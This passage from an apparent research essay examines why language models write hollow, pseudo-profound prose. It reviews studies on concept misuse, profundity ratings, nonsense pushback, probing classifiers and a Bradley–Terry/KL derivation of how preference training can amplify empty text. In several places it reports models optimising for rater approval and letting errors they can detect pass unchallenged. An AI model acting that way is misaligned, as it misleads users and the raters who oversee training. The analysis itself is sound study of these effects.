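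None of this does much to explain pseudo-profound text, because this kind of bullshit can be clear, as the story about Major is. Fisher points out that Hicks and his colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT's sentences are nonsense. Her definition also leaves out fiction, because people who ask for a story don't expect reliable information. Many requests that lead to hollow writing, such as requests for a short story or something profound about time, aren't for facts either.

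### Correct definitions, wrong use

A more direct test of understanding is whether a model can use the concepts it can define. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. A student who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes. A handful of well-chosen questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a keystone, can therefore rule out all the likely misunderstandings.

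Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. A model that misunderstands a concept in a way no person does could agree with f* on S and still differ from it elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

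They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept it defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate measures how often the models failed these tasks.

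| Task | All models | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The classification rates are doubled so that guessing gives a rate of 1, so a rate of 0.55 means about 27% of the answers were wrong. The other two rows give the share of failures without doubling.

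The models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time on average, with a rate of under 2% for o3-mini and about a third for GPT-4o. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, produced right and deliberately wrong answers, and graded them. About 31% of the grades differed from what they should have been. In one case, a model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but did not accept its own answer when grading it.

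The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues say, with examples, that people who understood the concepts would not make the kinds of mistake they found, but they don't report a human error rate. Many people can define iambic pentameter and still write a line that doesn't scan. They also mention that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before we believe she understands it. When they added correct classifications to the keystone, the models did only modestly better on further questions, which weakens the objection but doesn't replace a human comparison. Developers have also since replaced all seven models with stronger ones.

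Even so, this is better evidence for the missing-understanding explanation than the octopus thought experiment or the charge of bullshit, because it concerns practical understanding, the ability to use a claim. A model might define grief well but be unable to use that definition in an essay. The results are also a reason not to rely on paraphrase alone to test whether a model understands a sentence, since a good paraphrase may be as misleading as a good definition.

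But one of the study's own examples shows why a model that fails to use a concept may still grasp it. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote words that didn't rhyme where they should have. When asked about the result, it seemed to recognise that they didn't rhyme, so at least in this case it was better at judging rhymes than at writing them.

### Learning without an upbringing

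In a recent version of the view, the problem lies in how models acquire knowledge. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) compares how models gather data with how people build scientific knowledge.

 

*More problems of large language models in comparison with human knowledge* (2026), by Collins and Thorne with Robert Evans and Paul Newbury, sorts the failures of language models into 13 kinds. Three are failures of reflexivity, four concern how models interact with people, and six are simple technical mistakes. The main cause of all 13 is where the models get their information.

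*New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), Cardiff Met's announcement of the paper, describes that cause as a lack of socialisation. People learn from families, schools and communities how to judge whether evidence is good enough and when to admit that they don't know. Models learn from text without this socialisation, and tend to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. The researchers call this tendency a "response imperative".

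The response imperative could help to explain empty writing. A person with nothing to say about time can decline to write about it, while a model that always answers will fill the page. But all language models lack socialisation, and Arena found that some still push back on nonsense far more often than others, so this lack can't by itself explain the difference. ChatGPT also stopped supplying Fisher with the story about the pond between October and November 2023, without having been socialised in the meantime. Something else affects whether a model answers without a basis, and training is an obvious candidate.

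### Why solemn, and not plainly wrong?

Even if models lack understanding in one of these senses, it doesn't follow that their writing should sound profound. The octopus answered A with a cheerful cliché. GPT-2 answered the question about the bear with a threat, ChatGPT made up a light-hearted anecdote about a prime minister, and GPT-4o wrote lines that didn't rhyme. Each has served as evidence that models lack understanding or write without regard for truth, but none is solemn or abstract.

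A writer who doesn't understand grief could write that it lasts exactly nine days, which is plainly worded but false. He could also write that grief is sad, or write something confused that impresses nobody. A lack of understanding could lead to any of these, so it gives no particular reason to expect "Grief is the silent architecture of becoming."

The point can be put in terms of probability:

P(empty and solemn) = P(empty) × P(solemn, given empty)

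Suppose, for illustration, that a lack of understanding raises the share of empty passages from 10% to 60%, and that one empty passage in twenty is solemn. Solemn, empty passages then rise from 0.5% to 3% of all passages, but most empty passages are still of other kinds. Most would be solemn only if something raised the one-in-twenty share, and a lack of understanding doesn't do that on its own.

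A lack of understanding doesn't necessarily make writing empty. A program that understands nothing can reproduce a proverb, and the proverb will mean as much as it does in a book. People who understand their language well can also write empty sentences or be impressed by them, as the students in Pennycook's study were.

Defenders of the missing-understanding explanation can try to explain the solemn tone as imitation. People often write solemnly about grief, time and death, and a model trained on their writing will learn to do the same. Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning gives this account a theoretical basis. The tone of a funeral address comes largely from its vocabulary and rhythm, which a model can copy from the text, but its insight depends on what the speaker means. A learner that is good at form and poor at meaning should therefore pick up the tone more fully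 than the thought, and produce writing that is both solemn and empty.

This is a reasonable account of hollow writing on solemn subjects. If it is right, a model's tone should follow the genre, solemn in a eulogy and plain in a repair manual. If the model also writes solemnly where people don't, copying doesn't fully explain the solemnity. Researchers could check this by comparing models' prose with human prose in several genres. *The BS-meter* (Trevisan, Giddens et al., 2024) contrasted typical ChatGPT text with 1,000 scientific publications, and a similar comparison with eulogies, sermons and self-help books would be more informative about solemnity.

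Imitation would produce the solemn tone whether or not the model understood anything, which is a problem for defenders. A model with an excellent grasp of grief would have been trained on the same eulogies. In this account, the lack of understanding still explains why the thought is missing, but it needs independent evidence, which the solemn tone doesn't provide.

Defenders could also say that abstract words are easier to use without contact with the world. The octopus can't tell a coconut from a rope, but no one can point to "becoming", so a model that has only text may be less likely to go wrong with abstractions. But models write about ropes and coconuts all the time, and hollow writing isn't always abstract. GPT-5's line about counting the German language's teeth uses an ordinary verb and a concrete noun.

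A better suggestion is that raters catch plain mistakes. A rater can mark down the claim that grief lasts nine days, but there is nothing definite to correct in the claim that grief is the silent architecture of becoming. Over many rounds of training, a model that often had nothing true to say might be left with the failures that raters couldn't identify. This would explain why its empty writing is vague and grand, but only if raters can't tell depth from its imitation, which is what the training-signal explanation assumes.

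Hicks and his colleagues give a similar human example: student papers full of fancy words from a thesaurus, chosen to give an impression of understanding. The student's ignorance explains why he has nothing to say, but he uses the thesaurus because he wants to impress someone, probably the person who will grade the paper. If the grade depended on admitting what he didn't know, the same student might write a short, honest page without understanding the subject any better.

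An experimenter could separate the two causes by varying the tone of a request while keeping its subject fixed. One request could ask a model for a solemn paragraph on grief, and another for a plain paragraph that makes one claim about grief and defends it against an objection. If the plain paragraphs are also empty, or are wrong about grief, a lack of understanding becomes more likely. If they make claims that survive questioning, the model could write something substantive about grief but didn't when asked for solemnity. Careful readers would have to judge whether the claims were insights or commonplaces, because writing "grief is sad" in plain words doesn't show that a model can write anything deep.

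## Can models tell a deep statement from a hollow one?

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (2023) directly tested recognition of hollow statements in models that developers have since replaced. Eugenio Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave GPT-4 and five other models the rating task that Pennycook had given to people. The task used the 30 hollow statements from Pennycook's second study, plus ten motivational quotations and ten plain truths. Each model answered with a single number from 1 to 5. The researchers ran every experiment 20 times because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next.

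GPT-4's ratings of the hollow statements averaged 3.70, between "fairly profound" and "definitely profound". The 198 people in Pennycook's study averaged 2.56.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues also made 60 new hollow statements, half from the same sources as the originals and half by swapping words in the originals for related ones. The new statements got similar ratings, so it probably made little difference whether GPT-4 had met the originals in training. The labels weren't perfect, though. A high rating would be reasonable for one example from the reworked set, "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past", because it clearly means that someone who forgives stops wishing that things had gone differently.

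### A generous scale

GPT-4 ranked the three kinds of statement in the same order as people did, with plain truths lowest, hollow statements in the middle and motivational quotations highest. It also rated all three kinds higher than people did, and the gap didn't differ significantly from one kind to another (p = .39).

GPT-4 seems to rate statements too high but rank them correctly, like a teacher who gives every essay ten marks too many. It rated hollow statements 1.14 points higher than people did, and subtracting about that much from every rating would bring them roughly into line with people's. This suggests a miscalibrated scale more than an inability to tell deep statements from hollow ones.

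But getting the order right is not very hard. "Newborn babies require constant attention" contains no grand abstractions, so a model could rank it below the hollow statements by vocabulary alone. Hollow statements are harder to tell from motivational quotations, and with only ten quotations the study could easily have missed a modest difference in how much GPT-4 overrated each kind. Among statements of the same kind, those that GPT-4 rated higher also tended to get higher ratings from people, but the relationship was weak, with one extra point from GPT-4 corresponding to 0.15 of a point from people.

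People's ratings of the hollow statements are also too high to treat as correct. Herrera-Berg and colleagues count any rating below 3 as a judgement that a statement isn't profound, so by their standard people detected the hollow statements and GPT-4 didn't. But a 2 on this scale means "somewhat profound". If an empty sentence deserves a 1, people overrated the hollow statements by 1.56 points and GPT-4 by 2.70.

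The generous-teacher account doesn't fit every model. Flan-T5 and Vicuna, two smaller models, overrated only the hollow statements, and Llama-2 overrated every kind of statement, the hollow ones most. Subtracting a constant from these models' ratings would still leave the hollow statements too high relative to the others. Tk-Instruct, trained on more than 1,600 tasks, had the opposite bias. It gave hollow statements low ratings, but it also underrated the motivational quotations, so its low ratings are poor evidence that it recognized the hollow statements as hollow.

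### Examples and reasoning

The first prompt repeated the instructions that Pennycook had given to people, which never mention that a statement might mean nothing. Two other prompts added examples, one hollow sentence in one prompt and three in the other, and explained that these were not profound because their words had no meaning when put together. With either prompt, GPT-4's ratings of hollow statements fell below 3 and did not differ significantly from people's. Its ratings of the quotations and the plain truths didn't change significantly.

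If the examples had only made GPT-4 rate everything lower, the quotations would have lost points too. GPT-4 must therefore have been able to tell the hollow statements from the quotations, but had not used this ability under the original instructions. A single example was enough to make it do so, as one would expect if it already had the ability.

It is less clear what GPT-4 was detecting. One of the examples was "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity." Many hollow statements in the test use similar spiritual vocabulary, whereas a typical motivational quotation is "Your teacher can open the door, but you must enter by yourself." GPT-4 could have learned from the example to mark down spiritual words whether or not the sentence means anything. Checking this would require sentences that use such words to make a real claim, such as "Karma comforts the fortunate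 most, because it tells them that they earned their luck." If GPT-4 marked that down too, its ratings were based on vocabulary.

The smaller models gained much less from the examples and went on overrating hollow statements.

Another seven prompts were meant to make the models reason. One told them to "think step by step", and the rest told them to compare each statement with plain sentences, motivational sentences or both. None of the seven prompts significantly lowered GPT-4's ratings of hollow statements. But the models could answer with only one token, the rating. Step-by-step prompting normally works because a model writes out intermediate steps and can then use them in its answer. These models couldn't write any steps, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

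### Preference training and higher ratings

Herrera-Berg and colleagues found that Llama-2 gave consistently higher ratings with RLHF than without it. They suggest that RLHF may make models "overly credulous". They also suggest that the bias may come from the original training data, and that detecting hollow statements may depend on a model's ability "to represent actual meaning". They therefore allow for both a training signal and a lack of understanding as explanations. Thomas reports only the lack of understanding, describing their interpretation as a failure of representation.

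The Llama-2 result gives the training-signal explanation only limited support. RLHF raised the ratings of all three kinds of statement, as would be expected if it made the model more encouraging in general. A preference for hollow statements in particular would have raised their ratings more than the others. But the gap between Llama-2's ratings and people's varied slightly less across the kinds of statement with RLHF (effect size .09) than without it (.13). Llama-2 also heavily overrated the statements without RLHF, so preference training can't be the only source of the bias.

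The comparison may not isolate the effect of RLHF either. Meta trained the chat version of Llama-2 on example answers before applying RLHF. If the other version was the base model, the higher ratings could come from either stage of training.

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) found that models accepted fewer popular misconceptions about psychology than people do. With a neutral prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 8% of the myths and GPT-4o 24%, while earlier research had found rates of 51% and 63% among people. This is evidence against the idea that post-training makes models credulous in general. However, the models' training data may include corrections of these myths, and nobody publishes corrections of randomly generated sentences, so a model could still overrate sentences that make no claim.

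### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the rating experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is Arena's test of how models respond to nonsense. Peter Gostev compiled its 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. They use real technical terms but make no sense. Among OpenAI's models, the rate of clear pushback rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Among Google's, it rose from 15% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% with Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

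Larger models did better on average, but size explains only part of the difference. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), objected to 78% of the questions, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, objected to 13%. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense. That is plausible, but the test measures whether a model objects, and a model may detect the nonsense and answer anyway.

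Research on false statements provides better evidence for this gap between noticing and objecting. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) measured how often models object when a user's message contains a factual error. Intervening while the models were answering made them object more often. In English, some of them then objected as often as they did when asked directly to verify the statement. They also objected to more true statements. Evidently, these models could already identify errors that they had let pass. The same may be true of hollow sentences, although a factual error is usually easier to check.

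Arena also found that letting models reason at length often reduced their pushback. It suggests that reasoning training may teach models to solve whatever problem they get, so they put the extra effort into constructing an answer. The grading may also contribute. According to Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on a personal blog, reasoning made Claude's answers shorter on average and other models' answers longer, and the grading penalises an answer in which the help outweighs the objection. If so, a model that objects and then tries hard to be useful could score worse than one that only objects.

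As with GPT-4's examples, explicit criteria seem to help. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, a detailed description of several kinds of bullshit and asked it to label passages. It agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. The raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On passages where at least 80% of raters agreed, o3-mini matched them every time. This supports the idea that a model can recognise clear cases when it is told what to look for. In unclear cases, a model's "error" may only mean that its label matched the minority's.

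### What a classifier can find inside a model

A model's rating of a sentence depends on both how the model represents the sentence and how it uses the rating scale. To study the representation directly, Thomas examined the numbers that the base model Llama-3 8B computes when it reads a statement. The study used 200 deep, 200 hollow and 200 plain statements. The deep ones were quotations from writers such as Sophocles, Woolf and Baldwin. A program generated the hollow ones by fitting 500 words and phrases into 130 sentence templates, and Claude wrote the plain ones.

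For each token, the last layer of Llama-3 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers. Thomas averaged these lists over all the tokens in a statement and trained a simple classifier to predict from the average whether the statement was deep, hollow or plain. For each kind, the classifier multiplies the numbers by a set of weights and adds up the results, then picks the kind with the highest total. It classified 98.33% of the statements correctly. The reported errors are consistent with a test on 120 statements, 40 of each kind, in which the classifier made only two mistakes, labeling one deep statement hollow and another plain.

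A base model seems to distinguish deep from hollow statements almost perfectly before any preference training, but the classifier only had to tell famous authors' statements from a template program's output. Thomas acknowledges that differences in style may have helped it. The 200 hollow statements also came from 130 templates, so some in the test set probably shared a template with statements in the training set.

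Word frequency alone distinguishes the deep statements from the hollow ones fairly well. On the scale Thomas used, the words in the deep statements had an average frequency of 5.95 (with a standard deviation of 0.41), and those in the hollow statements 5.26 (0.35). If both sets follow a bell curve, a rule that calls a statement deep when its average exceeds 5.6 would classify about 82% of the statements correctly without using their meaning. The classifier was much more accurate, but it could also use any other difference between quotations and templates.

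A fairer test would be to train the classifier on these statements and then apply it to matched pairs like the two sentences about promises. If it still got most of them right, it would have learned to detect something closer to depth. If its accuracy fell to 50%, it would probably have learned to recognise the source.

Suppose a classifier passed that test. The model might still make no use of what the classifier found. A recording of a speech contains information about the size of the room, and an engineer can extract it from the echo, but a listener who is following the argument may pay no attention to it. Similarly, suppose a network describes each sentence by two numbers, x and y, where x is 1 for deep sentences and 0 for hollow ones, and y runs from 0 to 1 as a sentence gets more abstract. Suppose the network then rates profundity as

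rating = 1 + 4y

Suppose a variable x inside a model encodes whether a sentence is deep or hollow, but the model rates sentences only by how abstract they are. A classifier that reads x will be right every time, yet the model will give the same rating to a deep sentence and a hollow one that are equally abstract. A classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate even if the model can't tell deep from hollow in anything it says or writes. To find out whether the model uses x, researchers have to change x and check whether the model's output changes.

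Thomas also drew a three-dimensional map of the statements in which those with similar numbers sit close together. The plain statements formed a largely separate group, while the deep and hollow ones partly overlapped. Position along the map's main axis correlated strongly with how concrete the words were (r = .66). Thomas concludes from this that the model encodes abstraction and other features of style but doesn't represent profundity as a distinct dimension.

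The map can't support the negative half of that conclusion, because its main axis shows only where the statements differ most. Photographs of people may differ most in brightness but still contain enough detail to tell one face from another. In Thomas's own data, word frequency differed greatly between deep and hollow statements but had no correlation with the main axis (r = −.01), so a property can be absent from that axis and still separate the two kinds of statement. In a popular post about the research, Thomas goes further and says that models which sound wise are picking up on abstract vocabulary, but the study didn't examine anything a model wrote to sound wise.

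Thomas tested the chat version of Llama-3 8B differently, by asking it to rate the similarity of pairs of statements from 0 to 100. The test used 180 of the 600 statements and presented pairs in both orders, for a total of 32,400 comparisons. A map based on these ratings showed more overlap between the deep and hollow statements than the base model's map did. Thomas suggests that preference training may have weakened the distinction, perhaps by rewarding models for treating abstract language as meaningful, but calls this explanation speculative.

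The comparison doesn't show that preference training did any harm, because it sets one model's internal numbers against another model's ratings. A rating from 0 to 100 carries far less information than a list of 4,096 numbers. The second model was also asked to rate similarity, not depth, so it could correctly rate a deep sentence about love and a hollow one about love as similar because they share a subject. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to compare the internal numbers of a model's versions before and after it for the same statements, and compare both versions' answers to the same questions.

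### Nonsense that means something

A model that calls every strange sentence empty would do well on a test made up only of hollow sentences. *Drivel-ology* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models wrongly dismiss sentences that look like nonsense but have a point. One example is "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise." The speaker's self-contradiction satirizes people who show their politics by shopping. Wang and colleagues collected 600 such sentences in six languages, mostly from social media, and 600 others for comparison.

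In one task, models had to classify sentences by whether they belonged to this genre, which Wang and colleagues call Drivelology. In another, they had to choose the right explanation of a sentence from five options. A harder version added "none of the above" as a sixth.

| Model | Identifies the genre | Picks the explanation (five options) | With "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.8% | 15.5% |
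| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 81.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.9% | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.0% | 83.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.7% | 77.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 58.6% | 77.6% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 57.8% | 77.4% | 1.7% |

The first column doesn't measure how well a model tells deep statements from hollow ones, because the comparison sentences included proverbs and meaningful quotations as well as pure nonsense. A model could get the genre wrong without mistaking an empty sentence for a meaningful one. Some of the sentences treated as nonsense also arguably have a meaning. One prompt gave "boys will be boys" as an example of a sentence without meaning, although people regularly use it to excuse bad behaviour.

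Choosing among explanations is a better test of understanding. Guessing would give 20%, and every model scored above 77%. Language models helped draft the options, so the right one may sometimes have stood out by its style. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models consistently fail to grasp such sentences.

Wang and colleagues base much of that claim on the harder version, where six of the seven models scored below the 17% or so expected from guessing among six options. A model that simply didn't understand the sentences should have scored near 17%. Scores of 2% or 5% mean that something repeatedly led the models to the wrong option, most likely the way they handled "none of the above". When prompted in English, Qwen3 models improved on this version from 6% with 4 billion parameters to about 46% with 14 billion, but only from 81% to 84% on the version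 with five options. So the large gain probably came more from handling the extra option better than from understanding the sentences better.

Models did less well when they had to write an explanation. GPT-4.1 graded the explanations from 1 to 5, and the averages ran from 2.63 for Llama-3 8B to 3.59 for DeepSeek-V3. It is hard to know how good 3.59 is without scores for explanations written by people. Wang and colleagues left out the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5, because of the cost.

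Results were worse in a small writing trial. Given only a brief description of the genre, GPT-4 wrote lines such as "He's an honest liar", which contains a contradiction but makes no point. When it had examples to follow, one sentence in twenty met all the requirements. It was a joke about a book so profound that the reader spent all night on the cover and still didn't understand it. GPT-4 wasn't among the models that chose explanations, so the two results don't show that any one model is better at choosing explanations than at writing, but they fit the common experience that getting a joke is easier than making one.

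### What makes a model rate prose highly

Researchers can also alter a good passage and see which changes lower a model's rating. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, did this with DeepSeek R1 and Qwen's QwQ, two models that reason at length before they answer. He took passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell and made six altered versions of each. The models then scored every version out of ten. The table shows the average drop in score for each alteration.

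| Alteration | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral, generic voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these together | 5.64 | 3.80 |

The figures for R1 are averages over five runs, and those for QwQ come from a single run with one missing score. Changes to vocabulary affected both models' scores least. In its written reasoning, R1 often praised an author's precise choice of words, but its score fell by less than half a point when Moëll replaced those words with common ones. A model's stated reasons for praising a passage may therefore be a poor guide to what affects its score.

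The small effect of vocabulary is some evidence that models don't judge writing mainly by impressive words. However, the word changes were mild. In the opening of Morrison's *Beloved*, "spiteful" became "mean" and "venom" became "anger". The replacements are plainer, but the original words aren't the abstract vocabulary of pseudo-profound text.

The fame of an author or work may also have influenced R1's scores. In a separate test on 30 texts, from novels to forum posts, R1 named the author or the work in its reasoning six times, always for a text in the top two of Moëll's six categories. The four literary passages it recognised averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't, by James Baldwin, got 8. Moëll then wrote imitations of five literary authors with new characters and settings, and these averaged 7.8, against 9.3 for the originals. He doesn't attribute the whole gap to fame, because an imitation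 of Morrison is probably worse than her own writing. Fame also can't explain all of R1's scores, because the heavily altered passages lost more than five points.

Moëll had no human scores for comparison, so he can't say whether R1 and QwQ are more or less sensitive to style than readers are. His alterations also made the prose plainer without making it hollow. With all the changes applied, the opening of *Beloved* becomes "The house was bad. It had bad feelings," which is clumsy but still makes a claim.

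An experimenter could test whether a model recognizes hollowness by keeping a passage's structure and voice while removing its sense. Morrison's opening, "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom", might become "124 was seasonal. Full of a ladder's grief." A model that follows the meaning should score the altered version much lower, while one that responds mainly to structure and voice might hardly change its score. AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026) reports that GPT models often rated pseudo-literary nonsense highly, even with their reasoning features switched on.

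## How could training come to reward the appearance of depth?

GPT-4 could separate hollow statements from meaningful quotations once given a prompt describing what to look for. If a model can do this and still writes hollow text, its training may have favoured such text, or at least not discouraged it. Preference training, where raters choose between answers, is the obvious stage to examine.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

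Suppose someone asks for a sentence about grief, and a model writes two answers. The first is "Grief returns on ordinary days because we notice much of what a person did for us only when nobody does it any more." The second is "Grief is the silent architecture of becoming." A rater picks one, and the developer stores the request, both answers and the choice, but usually not the rater's reason for it. The data is the same whether the rater chose the second answer because it was moving, because it was short, or by mistake.

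The developer then trains a reward model on many such records, usually on the assumption that its scores, r, relate to choices by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Only the gaps matter, since adding ten to every score changes no prediction. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, the formula gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between their scores.

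In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model to raise its scores. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits how far the model can exploit mistakes in the reward model, is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The best possible result is then

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

With only two kinds of answer, this takes a few lines to derive. Let q be the share of hollow answers before training and p the share afterwards, and let r_H and r_D be the rewards for hollow and deep answers. Training maximises

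p·r_H + (1 − p)·r_D − β[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp((r_H − r_D)/β)

This is Li and Liu's rule for the logarithm of the odds, written as a multiplication. Suppose raters prefer the hollow answer 60% of the time, β is 0.1, and 20% of the model's answers are hollow before training. The reward gap is ln 1.5, and dividing it by β gives 10 ln 1.5, so training multiplies the odds of a hollow answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The odds rise from 0.25 to about 14.4, so about 94% of answers end up hollow.

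| How often raters choose the hollow answer | Odds multiplied by | Final share of hollow answers |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.017 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 51% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 65% |
| 60% | 58 | 94% |

A slight preference can therefore have a large effect in either direction. If raters preferred the deep answer 60% of the time, the same training would almost eliminate hollow text. The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, a 60% preference for hollow answers would raise their share from 20% to only 27%.

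The example leaves a lot out. Real answers aren't simply deep or hollow, and raters also respond to their length, layout and accuracy. The reward model has to generalise from the answers in its training data, so it might give a high score to any sentence with enough abstract nouns. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the optimum, and they may rescale the rewards, so values of β are hard to compare between systems. The 60% could also be an average over very different raters. If a fifth of them always chose the hollow answer and the rest chose at random, the average would be 60%, and 94% of the trained model's answers would still be hollow.

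Training can produce mostly hollow text even when raters slightly prefer depth, if they prefer polish much more consistently. Suppose they choose a polished answer over a plain one 75% of the time, but have so much trouble judging depth that they choose a deep answer over a hollow one only 52% of the time. Suppose also that the rewards for polish and depth add up. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of polish by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the odds of depth by about 2.2. If one answer in 1,000 was deep before training, about two in 1,000 are deep afterwards, and nearly all the rest are polished and hollow.

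### Why raters might prefer hollow text

Raters notice a sentence's tone immediately but need time to check whether it still means something when paraphrased. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend about a minute on a judgement. A rater can read two short essays on grief in that time, but can hardly work out what each one claims.

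Raters also face no consequences when an answer impresses them but turns out to be bad. In an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people shopped with help from one of two chatbots, one trained on satisfaction at the end of a conversation and the other on satisfaction after a simulation of what happened next. Immediately after the conversation, shoppers rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether the product they had bought had the feature they needed, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Shoppers regretted 64% of purchases made with the first and 23% of those made with the second.

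The shoppers couldn't tell good advice from bad when they first rated it, but they eventually found out from the product. Someone who reads a hollow paragraph about grief gets no such check, and may be moved, give it five stars and never have a reason to think about it again.

Empty words can also make abstract images seem deeper. In *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019) showed 200 students 142 computer-generated abstract images. Each image had an even chance of appearing with a title from a website that strings together words common in the art world, such as "Evolving Model of Dreams". On the five-point scale from Pennycook's study, the images averaged 2.60 with a title and 2.31 without one (d = 0.43, a small to medium effect).

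Any title might raise ratings by suggesting that someone had taken trouble over the picture, so a second study added dull titles such as "Canvas 8". Images with dull titles averaged 2.33, about the same as untitled images at 2.30, while images with empty, grand titles averaged 2.68. The effect also appeared with real abstract art from the Museum of Modern Art, which averaged 2.99 with an empty, grand title, 2.70 with a dull one and 2.76 with none.

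Since the program paired titles and images at random, the titles couldn't have explained anything about the pictures. An opening line about "the architecture of becoming" might similarly improve a rater's impression of an ordinary essay. However, the students rated only profundity, and Turpin and colleagues leave open whether the titles affect how much people like a work or what they would pay for it. Preference training depends on which answer a rater chooses overall, and a rater who finds one answer more profound may still choose the plainer one, especially for a practical question.

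Turpin and colleagues describe bullshit as a low-effort strategy. Someone who wants to succeed can spend years acquiring a skill, or can more quickly learn to impress people. The shortcut works best where success depends on impressions, so it may help an artist but won't help a sprinter, whose race is timed. Their theory is about people who compete for prestige, but a language model can learn the same strategy without that motive. If it can produce grand phrases more easily than insights and raters reward both about equally, training will mostly produce grand phrases. The theory also implies that hollow writing should be more common in essays than in mathematics.

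Raters may also favour text because it is familiar. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and find it in preference data. To see what it could do, suppose the reward for an answer includes α times the logarithm of the answer's old probability. The result of training becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r/β)

where r is now the rest of the reward. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Of two equally good answers, one that was four times as probable as the other becomes sixteen times as probable.

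Typicality bias is a better explanation of why models' writing is trite than of why it is sometimes strange. It would favour stock phrases about grief as a journey over an insight, which is likely to be less familiar. But it can't easily explain GPT-5's line about politely counting the German language's teeth, which no rater can have found familiar. Nor would it favour a grand cliché over a plain truism.

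### What preference training did to models

*Machine Bullshit* compared models before and after RLHF, looking both at indifference to the truth and at empty language. Its measure of indifference, the Bullshit Index, uses two facts about each statement: the probability p that the model gives to the statement's being true, and y, which is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if the model claims that it is false. The index is

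BI = 1 − |r|, with r = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/s) × √(k(1 − k))

Here r is the correlation between p and y. The average p is μ₁ for statements the model labels true and μ₀ for those it labels false, s is the standard deviation of p, and k is the share of statements it labels true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls the first and third true, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86, because its claims have little to do with its beliefs. A systematic liar would call only the last two true. That makes r −0.99 and the index again 0.01, so the index separates lying from bullshit, as Frankfurt did.

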